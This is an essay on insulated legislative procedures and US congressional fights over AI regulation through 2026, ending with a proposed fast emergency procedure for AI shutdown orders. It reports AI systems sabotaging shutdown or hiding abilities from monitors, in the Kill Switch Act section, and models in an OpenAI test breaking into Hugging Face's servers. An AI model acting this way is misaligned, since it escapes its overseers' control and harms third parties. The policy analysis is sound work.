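The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in *The Dignity of Legislation* (1999) that laws deserve respect partly because they come from a large assembly of people who disagree. Majority voting gives each member's view equal weight and does not require anyone to pretend that the losers were foolish or selfish. On this view, a ban on amendments can do harm even if the drafters write a better law than the legislature would have. An up-or-down vote preserves some of what Waldron values, since members still debate the package and a majority still decides.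 A package that takes effect without a vote in favour, as the base-closure lists did, preserves much less.

The political scientist Peter Mair argued that parties had moved away from their supporters and closer to the state, so they spent more effort on governing and less on representing people. International commitments also left them fewer policies to choose from. If all the main parties leave an issue to an outside body, voters can change the government without changing the policy. Follesdal and Hix, in *Why there is a Democratic Deficit in the EU*, likewise argue that a democracy needs competition over both leadership and policy.

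In *Will vs. Reason*, Caramani (2017) treats technocracy, or rule by experts, and populism as challenges to party government. Party government is based on the idea that people have conflicting interests, which parties combine into rival programmes for voters to choose between. Technocrats and populists both assume that society has a single common interest. Technocrats try to identify it through expert reasoning, while populists claim to know the will of the people. Both leave little room for bargaining with opponents.

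Some insulated procedures are closer to technocracy than others. A commission that ranks bases by military value comes close, but the supercommittee of 2011 did not, because its members supported their parties' conflicting programmes.

### The case for insulation

Moravcsik (2002), in *In Defence of the ‘Democratic Deficit’*, replied that critics of the European Union were comparing it with an ideal that no modern government meets. Most democracies already insulate courts, central banks and trade negotiators from politics to some degree, and Moravcsik gives three reasons for doing so. Specialists can handle technical questions that most citizens have no time to study. Courts can protect individuals and minorities from the majority. Insulated bodies can protect the majority from small groups with strong interests.

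Tariffs are the usual example of that last problem. Suppose a tariff gives 1,000 producers $10,000 each and costs 10 million consumers $2 each. The country loses $10 million overall, but every producer has a reason to lobby and hardly any consumer does. A legislature that responds to whoever lobbies it may therefore pass the tariff.

Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik, in *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* (2009), built a broader theory on this argument. They define democracy as the people's ability to govern themselves "on due reflection, over the long run", which makes participation only one of several democratic values. A procedure that reduces participation can still make a country more democratic if it restrains special interests, protects minorities or improves debate. Their main American example is trade. Logrolling in Congress led to record tariffs in 1930, and from 1934 Congress gave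 more control to the president, who answers to the whole country. They see fast track's ban on amendments as part of the same development.

Nzelibe (2016), in *The Illusion of the Free Trade Constitution*, questions the assumption that having a national electorate will lead presidents to resist protectionist lobbies. The 2025 tariffs support this doubt, since a president imposed them and majorities in both houses of Congress later voted against those on Canada.

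Gartzke and Naoi (2011), in *Multilateralism and Democracy*, object that special interests will turn their efforts to any body with the power to create winners and losers. They also accuse Keohane and his co-authors of confusing good results with democracy, since a procedure may produce better policies without giving people more control over them. Gartzke and Naoi therefore want anyone who limits representation to show that the benefits outweigh the loss and could not be achieved another way. Moravcsik puts the burden of proof on the critics, at least for the kinds of decision that democracies commonly delegate.

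In their reply, also called *Multilateralism and Democracy*, Keohane and his co-authors wrote that Gartzke and Naoi had confused representation with participation. Limiting who takes part can make a system more representative if it stops a small group from dominating. The base-closure deadlock supports their reply, because letting every member of Congress protect a local base produced a result that most of them did not want. The trade advisory committees support Gartzke and Naoi, because most of the advisers who could read the secret drafts came from business.

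The defenders accept some limits. Keohane and colleagues say it would be undemocratic for an elite body to keep overriding a popular will that was informed, fairly represented and respectful of rights. They think US membership of the World Trade Organization passes this test. Congress approved it in 1994 after a public debate, and Bob Dole, whom they describe as an opponent, lost the presidential election two years later. The vote in Congress is relevant evidence, but Dole's defeat is very weak evidence because voters choosing a president had many other issues in mind.

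Majone argued in 1996 that independent bodies raise few problems of legitimacy when their tasks are narrow, but that doubts grow as their role expands. If a central bank's main goal is stable prices, anyone can judge it by looking at inflation, but a body with many goals is much harder to judge. By 2014 Majone thought the euro-crisis measures had gone much too far, because they gave European institutions a say over national budgets and welfare systems.

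Moravcsik's defence also depends on which issues an insulated body handles. He pointed out that the EU was not mainly responsible for any of the five issues that mattered most to western European voters, which were health care, education, law and order, pensions and taxes. Fiscal commissions deal with several of these, so his argument supports them much less than it supports a body that sets technical standards.

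### Whether people accept decisions made without them

The political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse found that many Americans would accept decisions by experts who had nothing to gain from them. In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), they argued that people dislike political conflict and suspect politicians of serving themselves. Such people would probably prefer an independent commission to open bargaining in Congress, but only while they believe the commissioners are disinterested. Not all citizens share this view. Caramani's *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts* identifies separate groups with technocratic, populist and party-democratic attitudes in nine European countries.

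Experiments are better evidence than general attitudes to experts of how people react to a decision they dislike, because researchers can vary the procedure and the outcome separately. In December 2025 a researcher released two survey experiments about permits for wind turbines. Whether or not people already knew the outcome, they thought the process less fair and less legitimate when the state controlled it and the public had little input. Getting the outcome they wanted had about twice as large an effect.

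Suppose that getting the preferred outcome adds 2 points to someone's rating of a decision and an open procedure adds 1. If the effects simply add up, the ratings are as follows.

| | Closed procedure | Open procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Unwelcome outcome | 0 | 1 |
| Welcome outcome | 2 | 3 |

A closed procedure lowers the losers' opinion of the decision, and an insulated procedure needs the losers to accept it. Opening the procedure would recover only half of what they lost, and people who lose in an open procedure are less happy than people who get what they want from a closed one. *Exploring legitimacy in a municipal budget decision in Switzerland* cites earlier research that similarly found that involving citizens cannot fully make up for losing a vote.

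People may also call a procedure unfair because they dislike the result. In one experiment in *Limiting support for environmental policies* (2024), 495 participants read about a policy with a fair or unfair procedure and a fair or unfair distribution of costs and benefits, then rated how fair the procedure was. The description of the procedure accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in their ratings, while the description of the distribution accounted for about 21 per cent. The procedural descriptions may have been too mild to have much effect, but the result is a reason not to take complaints about procedure at face value.

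Politicians on the losing side may be able to soften their side's reaction to a decision. In *S.I. 3 Effects on losers*, people who disliked a decision rated its fairness 0.93 points lower than people who liked it. In a second study, reported in *S.I. 6 Effects on losers*, a general "good loser" message raised the losers' ratings by 0.35 points, from an average of 3.74. A politician's lament made no clear difference. Losing politicians may be less likely to send a "good loser" message after an insulated procedure if they believe they never had a fair chance.

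Losing repeatedly seems to do wider damage than losing once. Kern, Marien and Muradova (2024), in *Effect of accumulated losses on perceptions of legitimacy*, surveyed 2,146 people in Ireland and randomly assigned them to win or lose in three referendums. Each additional loss made people less willing to accept the decision and lowered their opinion of the process. After three losses, they also thought the political system was less legitimate. These were direct votes, so an open procedure does not prevent the problem. An insulated procedure could do the same damage if its packages keep imposing losses on the same people.

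All these experiments measure what people say in surveys. They do not show how many would protest, break the law or vote for a different party.

### Whether insulation causes a populist backlash

Some political scientists argue that independent bodies strengthen populists, a claim Voigt examines in *Non-Majoritarian Institutions*. Mair's argument suggests this could happen when none of the main parties opposes a policy, because voters who dislike it may turn to a candidate who attacks all of them. Caramani's 2017 article explains why populists and technocrats might both gain from dissatisfaction with parties, but it compares ideal types and does not test whether insulated procedures cause populism.

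US trade policy offers a rough test, because fast track's ban on amendments stayed in place while support for trade agreements changed greatly. The House approved the Tokyo Round agreements almost unanimously, NAFTA only narrowly and USMCA by a wide margin, so the ban alone cannot explain the differences. Tiefer (2015), in *Alongside the Fast Track*, attributes the close division over trade in the 1990s mainly to worries about jobs and economic insecurity. The main legal dispute affecting undecided members of Congress was over labour and environmental rules.

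The Congressional Research Service's *Fast-Track Legislative Procedures for Trade Agreements* lists four issues in the 1991 debate over extending fast track. Only one, the transfer of authority from Congress to the president, concerned the procedure itself. The other three concerned policy: the differences between worldwide and regional talks, the likely effects of an agreement with Mexico, and whether to cover subjects such as workers' rights and the environment.

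Critics complained about the procedure. The Nation's *A ‘Fast Track’ to Less Democracy and More Economic Dislocation* objected that Congress could say only yes or no to a "done deal". More than 2,000 organisations signed a letter against renewing fast track in 2015, according to IATP, a group that campaigns on farming and trade. But IATP also called the law bad for farmers, workers, consumers and the environment. In an earlier dispute, the Heritage Foundation's *Why Bush Needs the "Fast Track" for Trade Negotiations* noted that industries seeking protection from imports were among those trying to end fast track.

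Anger at the procedure is hard to separate from anger at the policy because, as Brainard and Shapiro observed, fast track had become a symbol of America's commitment to free trade. People could therefore oppose the policy by opposing the procedure. A better test would compare similar policies that Congress passed under different procedures. The closest example is probably the 2000 law that gave China permanent normal trade relations. Congress passed it as an ordinary law while fast track had lapsed, and competition from Chinese imports still became one of the main complaints against US trade policy.

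By 2016 Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Hillary Clinton all opposed the Trans-Pacific Partnership. Meyer and Sitaraman, in *Trade and the Separation of Powers*, describe this as part of a wider backlash against trade liberalisation. Trump later made trade deals that gave Congress an even smaller role than fast track had, which suggests that the exclusion of Congress was not his supporters' main grievance.

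Procedure may matter more when an agreement reaches further into domestic law. An opinion article in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution argued that trade agreements now aimed to make countries' regulations more alike, and that Americans had seen drafts of the Pacific agreement only through leaks. People who would tolerate secret talks about tariffs might not tolerate secret talks about medicines or the environment. The trade evidence suggests that a closed procedure can add to anger about an unpopular policy, but gives little support to the claim that the procedure causes that anger.

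### Partial remedies

Consulting people before the text is final can recover some of the information and representation that amendments would have provided. Fast track's consultation rules and negotiating objectives serve this purpose. *Fast Track for the Trans Pacific Partnership Accords with Democracy* (Law & Liberty) argues that the final vote also protects democracy, because by then members of Congress know what the agreement says. But Public Citizen (2015) complained that nobody could enforce the negotiating objectives, so the president could sign an agreement that ignored them and still get a vote.

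Consultation is also easy to drop. According to IATP, the first Trump administration stopped letting outside groups make presentations to negotiators and renegotiated parts of the agreement with South Korea without formally notifying Congress. Drafters have more reason to consult if they would lose the guaranteed vote by not doing so, and if someone other than their allies can enforce that penalty.

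An expiry date gives those who lost the vote another chance to defeat the law. Opponents of a permanent federal law must pass another law to repeal it, but if the law has an expiry date, either house can end it by refusing to renew it. But renewal may become another take-it-or-leave-it vote. If people have come to depend on the law, whoever drafts the renewal can demand a great deal, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model. An expiry date also does little for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as closing a base and selling the land.

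Later review can improve accountability if the package sets a clear measure of success and officials keep the necessary records. The Pentagon failed to keep such records for its base-closure savings.

Public pressure can sometimes correct a mistake without a formal review. Keohane and colleagues describe a 1991 ruling by an international trade panel against a US law that protected dolphins from tuna fishing. Environmental protests kept the ruling from taking effect. Another outcry led governments to relax the trade rules on drug patents in November 2001, after critics blamed the rules for putting AIDS medicines out of reach in poor countries. Congress had approved the agreement with those rules seven years earlier, and the correction came too late for patients who had needed the medicines in the meantime.

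## How AI bills have split Congress since 2025

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a general law on the safety of advanced AI, although members of both parties had proposed several. The most persistent dispute was over preemption, the use of federal law to override state laws. Preemption came to a vote in 2025 as one clause of a large budget package. Members also disagreed about child safety, jobs and China's access to AI technology.

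### The moratorium in the budget bill

In May 2025, House Republicans included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a package of tax and spending cuts. They used reconciliation, an expedited procedure that protects certain budget bills from a Senate filibuster.

The House considered the package under a closed rule that allowed two hours of debate and one motion to send the bill back to committee. The rule also treated a late set of changes as already adopted, so members could not vote on them separately (Congressional Record, *Providing for Consideration of H.R. 1, One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, 2025). The House took up the rule shortly before midnight and then passed the package by 215 to 214, with one member voting "present", according to the House Republican Cloakroom (2025).

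Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the package, later said publicly that she "did not know" about the AI clause. The Washington Examiner quotes her as saying she would have voted no if she had, which would have defeated the package 214–215. Republican leaders might have dropped the clause or found another vote, but her account suggests that the moratorium passed with the package partly because members had not noticed it. A press article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website reports that Mike Flood, a Nebraska Republican, had similar regrets about a clause limiting judges' power to punish contempt of court.

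The moratorium then had to satisfy the Senate's Byrd Rule, which bars measures that are mainly non-budgetary from reconciliation bills. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium so that states would have to pause their AI rules to remain eligible for additional grants from a federal programme to expand broadband. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, accepted this version.

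The rewritten moratorium complied with a rule meant to keep unrelated policies out of budget bills, but it also threatened rural internet projects, which gave opponents a new argument. Axios (2025) reports that campaign groups warned states they could lose their share of the programme's full $42 billion, not just the $500 million in new money. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, the opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states.

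Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that the moratorium would undermine state laws on children's online safety and privacy. She and Cruz agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt some state laws, but campaigners said the deal contained a loophole, and it collapsed. Blackburn then joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell and others in proposing an amendment to delete the moratorium.

The Senate adopted the amendment to remove the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, during a 27-hour session of votes on amendments. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the moratorium. Cruz had suggested a voice vote, but Blackburn asked for a recorded one, according to Axios. Cruz then voted against the moratorium he had proposed, so the tally overstates how many senators had opposed it all along. Once the moratorium was certain to lose, its supporters had little reason to defend it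 in public.

Without the moratorium, the package passed the Senate by 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, and the House by 218 to 214. The amendment was the opposite of a killer amendment, since it removed a provision that might have endangered the bill. Greene had said the moratorium had to be removed before the bill returned to the House. If she and one other supporter had voted no, the House would have tied and the bill would have failed.

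The episode is evidence both for and against a ban on amendments. Under a closed rule, the House passed a measure that probably could not have passed alone, and senators were able to remove it because they could amend the bill. If senators had also had to vote once on the whole package, one more Republican vote against it could have defeated it. But Blackburn, or any other Republican, might have been unwilling to reject the party's tax cuts over a clause about AI.

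### More attempts to override state laws

Supporters of preemption next tried to add it to the annual defence bill, another package that members are reluctant to defeat. The House majority leader, Steve Scalise, gave up in early December 2025. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* describes a coalition against preemption that included child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. Trump supported preemption, but Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) reported that it divided Republicans and that many of his prominent allies opposed it.

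The White House turned to executive action. A draft order from November directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made some federal grants depend on states' rules. Trump signed an order on preemption in December. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework for legislation. According to a summary by the law firm Proskauer, the framework covered child safety, copyright, companies' legal liability and preemption, and the White House asked Congress to pass a law by the end of the year.

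Congress was also short of time. Bloomberg Government's *AI Rules, China Exports, Youth Safety Lead Year-End Tech Agenda* (2025) listed preemption, limits on China's access to AI technology and children's online safety as competing priorities for the last weeks of 2025. By April 2026 lawmakers also had to deal with a war with Iran, government funding and the approaching elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress’ Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026). A guaranteed vote can help a measure that has enough support but no place on the calendar, though it is less useful when members disagree about the measure's contents.

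Some Republicans tried to settle the dispute through ordinary logrolling, trading one policy for another. In June 2026 Blackburn was negotiating a package that would pair preemption with the Kids Online Safety Act, age checks and the NO FAKES Act, which concerns unauthorised digital copies of people. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that her office promised not to accept "blanket preemption" of laws on AI or child safety. The package was meant to address an objection that had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium.

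### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to support a bill with preemption. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model, with its advanced cyber capabilities, had persuaded her to act. Two more Democrats and two more Republicans joined them.

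Under the draft, according to Roll Call, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people used the models. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, which the draft defined as foreseeable and material risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Auditors licensed by a federal centre would check the developers' work.

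This draft is separate from the FRONTIER Act, although both would have the government license outside evaluators. Critics compared the FRONTIER Act with Anthropic's leaked draft in October. Roll Call's June article was about the Great American AI Act, not the FRONTIER Act.

Almost all sides objected to the draft. The table lists some of the objections reported by Roll Call and in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

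| Critic | Main objection |
|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group | States could no longer go further than the federal rules |
| Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group | The federal safeguards were too weak to justify preemption |
| NetChoice, a technology industry group | Audits and data sharing could expose trade secrets |
| Leaders of teachers' and flight attendants' unions | The bill helped AI companies at workers' expense |
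| Public Citizen, a consumer group | Rules would mean little without federal staff to enforce them |
| Chip Roy, a conservative Republican representative | Preemption was a "non-starter" |

The Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and its outside audits, and would probably have supported the bill without preemption. NetChoice objected to the same audits, so a change that satisfied one group could have lost the other's support.

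One dispute was over what preemption would cover. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) argued that developing a model cannot be neatly separated from using it. Developers choose the training data and safety methods, so a state that wants to stop a biased hiring tool may need to regulate how a company built the underlying model. Even sympathetic readers could be unsure which state laws the draft would override. Trahan's office said that state safety laws for the most advanced models, including one in Illinois, would be "federalized", while the Washington Examiner reported that the draft would not override the Illinois measure.

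Opponents put particular pressure on Trahan. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts, and on 17 June a coalition of state groups asked her to reconsider, as Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports. The next day more than 130 organisations, including the service workers' union SEIU, urged congressional leaders to reject the draft. They argued in a letter, published in Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026), that states had coordinated their laws and that the conflicting rules the industry feared had not appeared.

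Ted Lieu, vice chair of the House Democratic caucus, also opposed the draft because it left out too many issues. He promised that a Democratic commission on AI would publish its own framework by the end of the year, according to 860 AM The Answer's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*.

Such a bargain can fail even when each half has majority support. Suppose 40 of 100 legislators want federal safety rules but not preemption, 35 want preemption but not the safety rules, and 25 want both. In separate votes, the safety rules would pass by 65 to 35 and preemption by 60 to 40. But if everyone in the first two groups dislikes the half they oppose more than they like the half they want, a package of both would fail by 25 to 75. A ban on amendments would not change the result, because most members object to the package as drafted.

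Congress never held a floor vote that would show how closely this example fits. The sponsors had published the draft to collect comments before introducing a bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026), so the objections could still have led to changes.

### What the midterm elections changed

In September 2026, a group of House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to postpone a recess due to last until early November. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that they wanted members to pass AI safeguards before leaving. In their statement, they conceded that "reasonable minds may disagree" about how to regulate the technology. Their agreement that Congress should act did not produce a bill that could pass.

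Democrats then won both chambers in November. From January 2027 they will choose the committee chairs and decide which AI bills get hearings and votes. IAPP had reported earlier in the year that Democrats' minority position mostly shut them out of digital policy. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) suggests the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, though the elections will not end the patchwork of state laws.

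The elections changed who controls the agenda but did less to settle the disagreement. Three of the six representatives behind the Great American AI Act are Democrats, but Lieu and many of the party's union allies oppose it. Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who wants preemption. AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, so members can learn little from the result about which version voters prefer.

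### What Congress could do in an emergency

Three other bills would give Congress very different roles, but none of them guarantees it a vote.

| Bill | What it would create | Congress's role | If Congress did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Power to order a shutdown | Receive a report | The order would stand |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Compulsory testing programme | Approve any new definition of the systems covered | The old definition would stay |
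| Economy of the Future Commission Act | Commission on AI and the economy | Receive recommendations | Existing law would stay |

Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) comes closest to an emergency procedure. The secretary of homeland security could order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system, but only after finding that a "covered incident" had already occurred. Some incidents would count even without deaths or damage, such as a system sabotaging a lawful shutdown, hiding its abilities from monitors or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Unintended behaviour would also count if it killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.

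A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would remain in force. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order, and disobeying it could cost up to $20 million a day.

The bill would require the secretary to report to Congress on the incident and the order, but it sets no deadline. Congress could cancel an order only by passing an ordinary law, which the president could veto. Unlike the base-closure law, the bill does not guarantee opponents a vote on disapproval. A wedge issue could keep Congress from passing the bill, but it could not delay a shutdown once the bill became law.

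The bill covers a company only if it offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it the year before, which could exclude a new model that the company uses only internally. The listed actions include stopping a system from running and cutting off its users, but not halting the training of a new one. However, the secretary could change the definitions by rule, and the list of actions is not exhaustive.

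Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill would require developers of advanced AI systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them. Developers that did not comply would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill would not require a system to pass the tests, and it would not give the secretary of energy power to order an emergency shutdown.

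The bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. The bill sets no deadline for that vote and does not limit debate, so 41 senators could block the change with a filibuster. If developers learned to build dangerous systems with less computing power, the bill would not cover those systems until Congress approved a new definition.

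The secretary would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of the bill becoming law and update it every year. The plan would include options for dealing with imminent dangers, but Congress would not have to vote on them.

The *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026*, sponsored by Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, addresses slower changes. Party leaders would appoint four members of Congress and six outside experts to the commission, and four deputy cabinet secretaries would serve as non-voting members. Within seven months the commission would estimate AI's effects on employment over the next five and ten years. After 13 months it would recommend laws on education, retraining, unemployment insurance and taxes. It would also study data centres' electricity needs.

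The commission is supposed to reach consensus, but it could adopt recommendations by a simple majority. That makes it easier to finish a report than it was for the Simpson-Bowles commission, which needed 14 of 18 votes. The recommendations would then go to a dozen congressional committees, none of which would have to act on them. This process may suit a study of jobs and taxes, but it would be far too slow for an emergency.

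### Whether AI caused any of these splits

Ordinary disagreement explains most of the divisions in Congress over these bills. Governors and attorneys general had state laws to protect, unions worried about workers, and companies wanted to keep their trade secrets. Campaign groups organised openly, with letters and advertisements that named the politicians they hoped to influence. Nothing in the record of these bills shows that AI persuasion or coordinated fake accounts split a coalition in Congress.

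The evidence of machine-written lobbying comes from outside Congress. The large number of comments sent to southern California's air-quality board and Max Weiss's experiment in Idaho suggest that software can imitate public opinion on a large scale, but neither shows that the comments changed an official's vote.

A hidden campaign might leave little trace, so the lack of evidence does not prove that nobody has tried one. Such a campaign could also matter without persuading many people, since the House passed the 2025 budget package by a single vote. To show that AI had split a coalition, researchers would need to find out who ran the accounts, which legislators or voters they reached and whether those people then changed their position. Researchers would find it especially hard to separate the campaign's effect from that of human campaigners making the same arguments, as they did about preemption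 in both 2025 and 2026.

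## When an insulated procedure would suit emergency AI measures

Nobody appears to have published a plan for putting emergency AI measures through a procedure like the one for base closures. The nearest proposal, in O'Keefe's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026), concerns the government's own use of AI. Congress would ban AI systems from sensitive work such as criminal investigations and domestic military deployments, then consider exceptions one at a time. The default is strong, because a system would stay banned if Congress did nothing, but each exception would be an ordinary bill that members could amend, with no deadline for a vote. The conditions, scores and design that follow are therefore inferences from base closures, trade agreements and the other cases, and no legislature has tried them on AI.

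### Seven conditions

Seven conditions help to explain where insulated procedures worked and where they failed, although no case met all of them.

- Legislators agree on the goal. Most members of Congress wanted fewer bases, but the parties never agreed on whether to reduce the deficit through taxes or spending cuts.
- Legislators do not know who will lose when they authorise the procedure. Members voted for the 1990 base-closure law before the commission had a list, while senators stopped the veterans' commission after seeing which hospitals might close.
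- Published criteria can rank the choices. A commission can compare two bases by military value, but no similar test compares a tax rise with a pension cut.
- Both parties trust the drafter. In 1990 the House refused to let the Pentagon choose bases without a commission.
- A majority would find failure worse than the package. Share prices fell on the day the House rejected the bank rescue, while the automatic spending cuts of 2011 were 13 months away.
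- Drafters have time to prepare. Treasury officials wrote the bank rescue in days, and the Treasury announced a different plan less than two weeks after it passed.
- The government can reverse the measure. This does not help a package to pass, but it limits the harm if the drafters were wrong and nobody could amend their text.

Failing a single condition can stop a procedure, as happened with the veterans' commission. Total scores would hide this, so the table below omits them.

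### Four AI measures

The scores are rough judgments about Congress in December 2026.

| Condition | Temporary halt to large training runs | Order to shut down one model | Limits on data-centre computing | Agreement with China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the goal | Partly | Mostly | No | Partly |
| Losers unknown at authorisation | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Criteria can rank the choices | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
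| Trusted drafter | No | No | No | Partly |
| Failure worse than the package | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Time to prepare | Yes | For the rules, not the order | Yes | Yes |
| Reversible | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | Partly |

The first three measures lack a drafter whom both political parties, the companies and safety groups would all trust. O'Keefe suggests giving Congress its own AI research office, with separate staff for the majority and the minority. Such an office could at least check a drafter's work.

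A halt to training would hurt companies that know in advance they would be affected. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs, the developers of the most advanced models, and all of them would have reason to fight the authorising law. A limit based on computing power would be simple to apply, but it could go out of date. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), for example, would let a Commerce Department official raise its computing threshold but not lower it, so it could miss dangerous models that needed less computing power. Companies could resume training after a halt, but they could not recover the lost months, which foreign rivals might have used to catch up.

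Shutting down a single model has broader support. Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). In November 2026 California officials and the sponsors of another federal bill, the SAFE AI Act, also proposed emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that the summaries of these proposals did not specify what evidence would justify using the powers. A shutdown is fairly easy to reverse if the developer keeps the model, as the AI Kill Switch Act would require. Hospitals or utilities that relied on the model could still suffer in the meantime.

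Limits on data centres look most like base closures, since a commission could rank sites by their electricity use or security. But members of Congress agreed that some bases should close and disagreed about which. They disagree about whether to limit data centres at all, which a commission cannot settle by ranking sites. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to halt construction until federal safeguards exist, as IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders, AOC Push for Pausing Data Centres to Regulate AI Progress* reports, while the Trump administration backs rapid expansion. Republicans also disagree among themselves about permits and energy demand, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican AI push hits internal resistance over data centers*.

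### Why an agreement with China resembles fast track

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that countries hold off on building AI far more capable than humans until they can do it safely. The idea has some support on the right. Before President Xi Jinping's visit in September 2026, a Washington Examiner opinion article, *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, urged President Trump to seek a strong agreement with China.

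Suppose the United States and China each agreed to limit their largest training runs and admit the other's inspectors. If Congress could amend the agreement, it might remove inspections in the United States and keep those in China. Chinese negotiators who expected this would refuse inspections from the start, just as the trading partner in the earlier example kept its beef market closed. A ban on amendments would let both sides offer more.

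The Congressional Research Service (2023) explains that Congress can already authorise the president to make an agreement within set aims, and can promise a fast-track vote if the president follows its negotiating requirements. But a president might skip the vote. The Congressional Research Service lists several trade deals since 2020 that presidents made without advance approval from Congress, including deals with the United Kingdom and the European Union in 2025. An AI agreement is also harder to check than a trade agreement. An exporter soon notices if a foreign government fails to cut a tariff, but a secret training run might go unnoticed for months. Members of Congress would probably want to know how inspections would work before giving up the power to amend.

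### How long each process takes

The table compares the time that legislatures have needed with the speed of a recent AI incident.

| Process | Start and finish | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 base closures | Congress authorised the round in 2001, and the House voted in October 2005 | About four years |
| 1991 base closures | Congress passed the law in late 1990, and the House voted in July 1991 | About nine months |
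| Trade agreement under the 2015 law | 90 days' notice before signing, then up to 90 days of session for the bill | Several months |
| 2008 bank rescue | The Treasury asked for new powers on 19 September, and the House passed the bill on 3 October | 14 days |
| OpenAI incident, July 2026 | Models reached the internet on 8 July and broke into another company's servers from 11 July | 3 days |

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills when the models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A security alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, and OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. If Congress had then taken only a week to vote, the vote would have come on 28 July, more than two weeks after the break-in began.

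Faster voting would not have solved the problem, because the people who could have stopped the test did not recognise the danger. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but staff decided not to stop the test. The AI Kill Switch Act would leave a similar gap, because the 15 days a company has to report an incident would start only once it became aware of the incident.

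An order to shut down one model therefore has to come before any vote. The US government has already taken models out of use without a vote in Congress. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security, and the company said it would disable both for all customers (DiMolfetta, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, 2026). *Anthropic incident leaves confusion about Trump administration's AI regulation* (Shivaram, 2026) describes confusion about whether the administration had the legal authority to suspend AI technology.

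### One possible design

Congress could remove some of that confusion by writing the emergency measures in advance. A commission would publish drafts of, say, a shutdown order and a temporary halt to training. It would hold hearings, and Congress would then amend the drafts and pass them as an ordinary law. Members would do most of their deliberating at this stage. After that, the law would work as follows:

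1. On day 0, a cabinet secretary finds that a danger meets the law's test and issues one of the prepared orders. It takes effect at once.
2. On day 1, the secretary sends Congress the finding and the evidence behind it.
3. By day 7 the House votes on whether to continue the order, and by day 10 the Senate does. Nobody can amend or filibuster the resolution, or hold it in committee.
4. If both houses approve and the president signs, the order lasts until day 60. Otherwise it ends on day 10.
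5. Another 60 days would require a new finding and another vote.

Members would have to decide on incomplete evidence. Suppose that keeping a model switched off from day 10 to day 60 would do the country 50 units of harm, and letting a dangerous model resume would do 500. Members should continue the order if they think there is more than a 10 per cent chance that the model is dangerous. If they insist on proof, they will end orders they should have kept.

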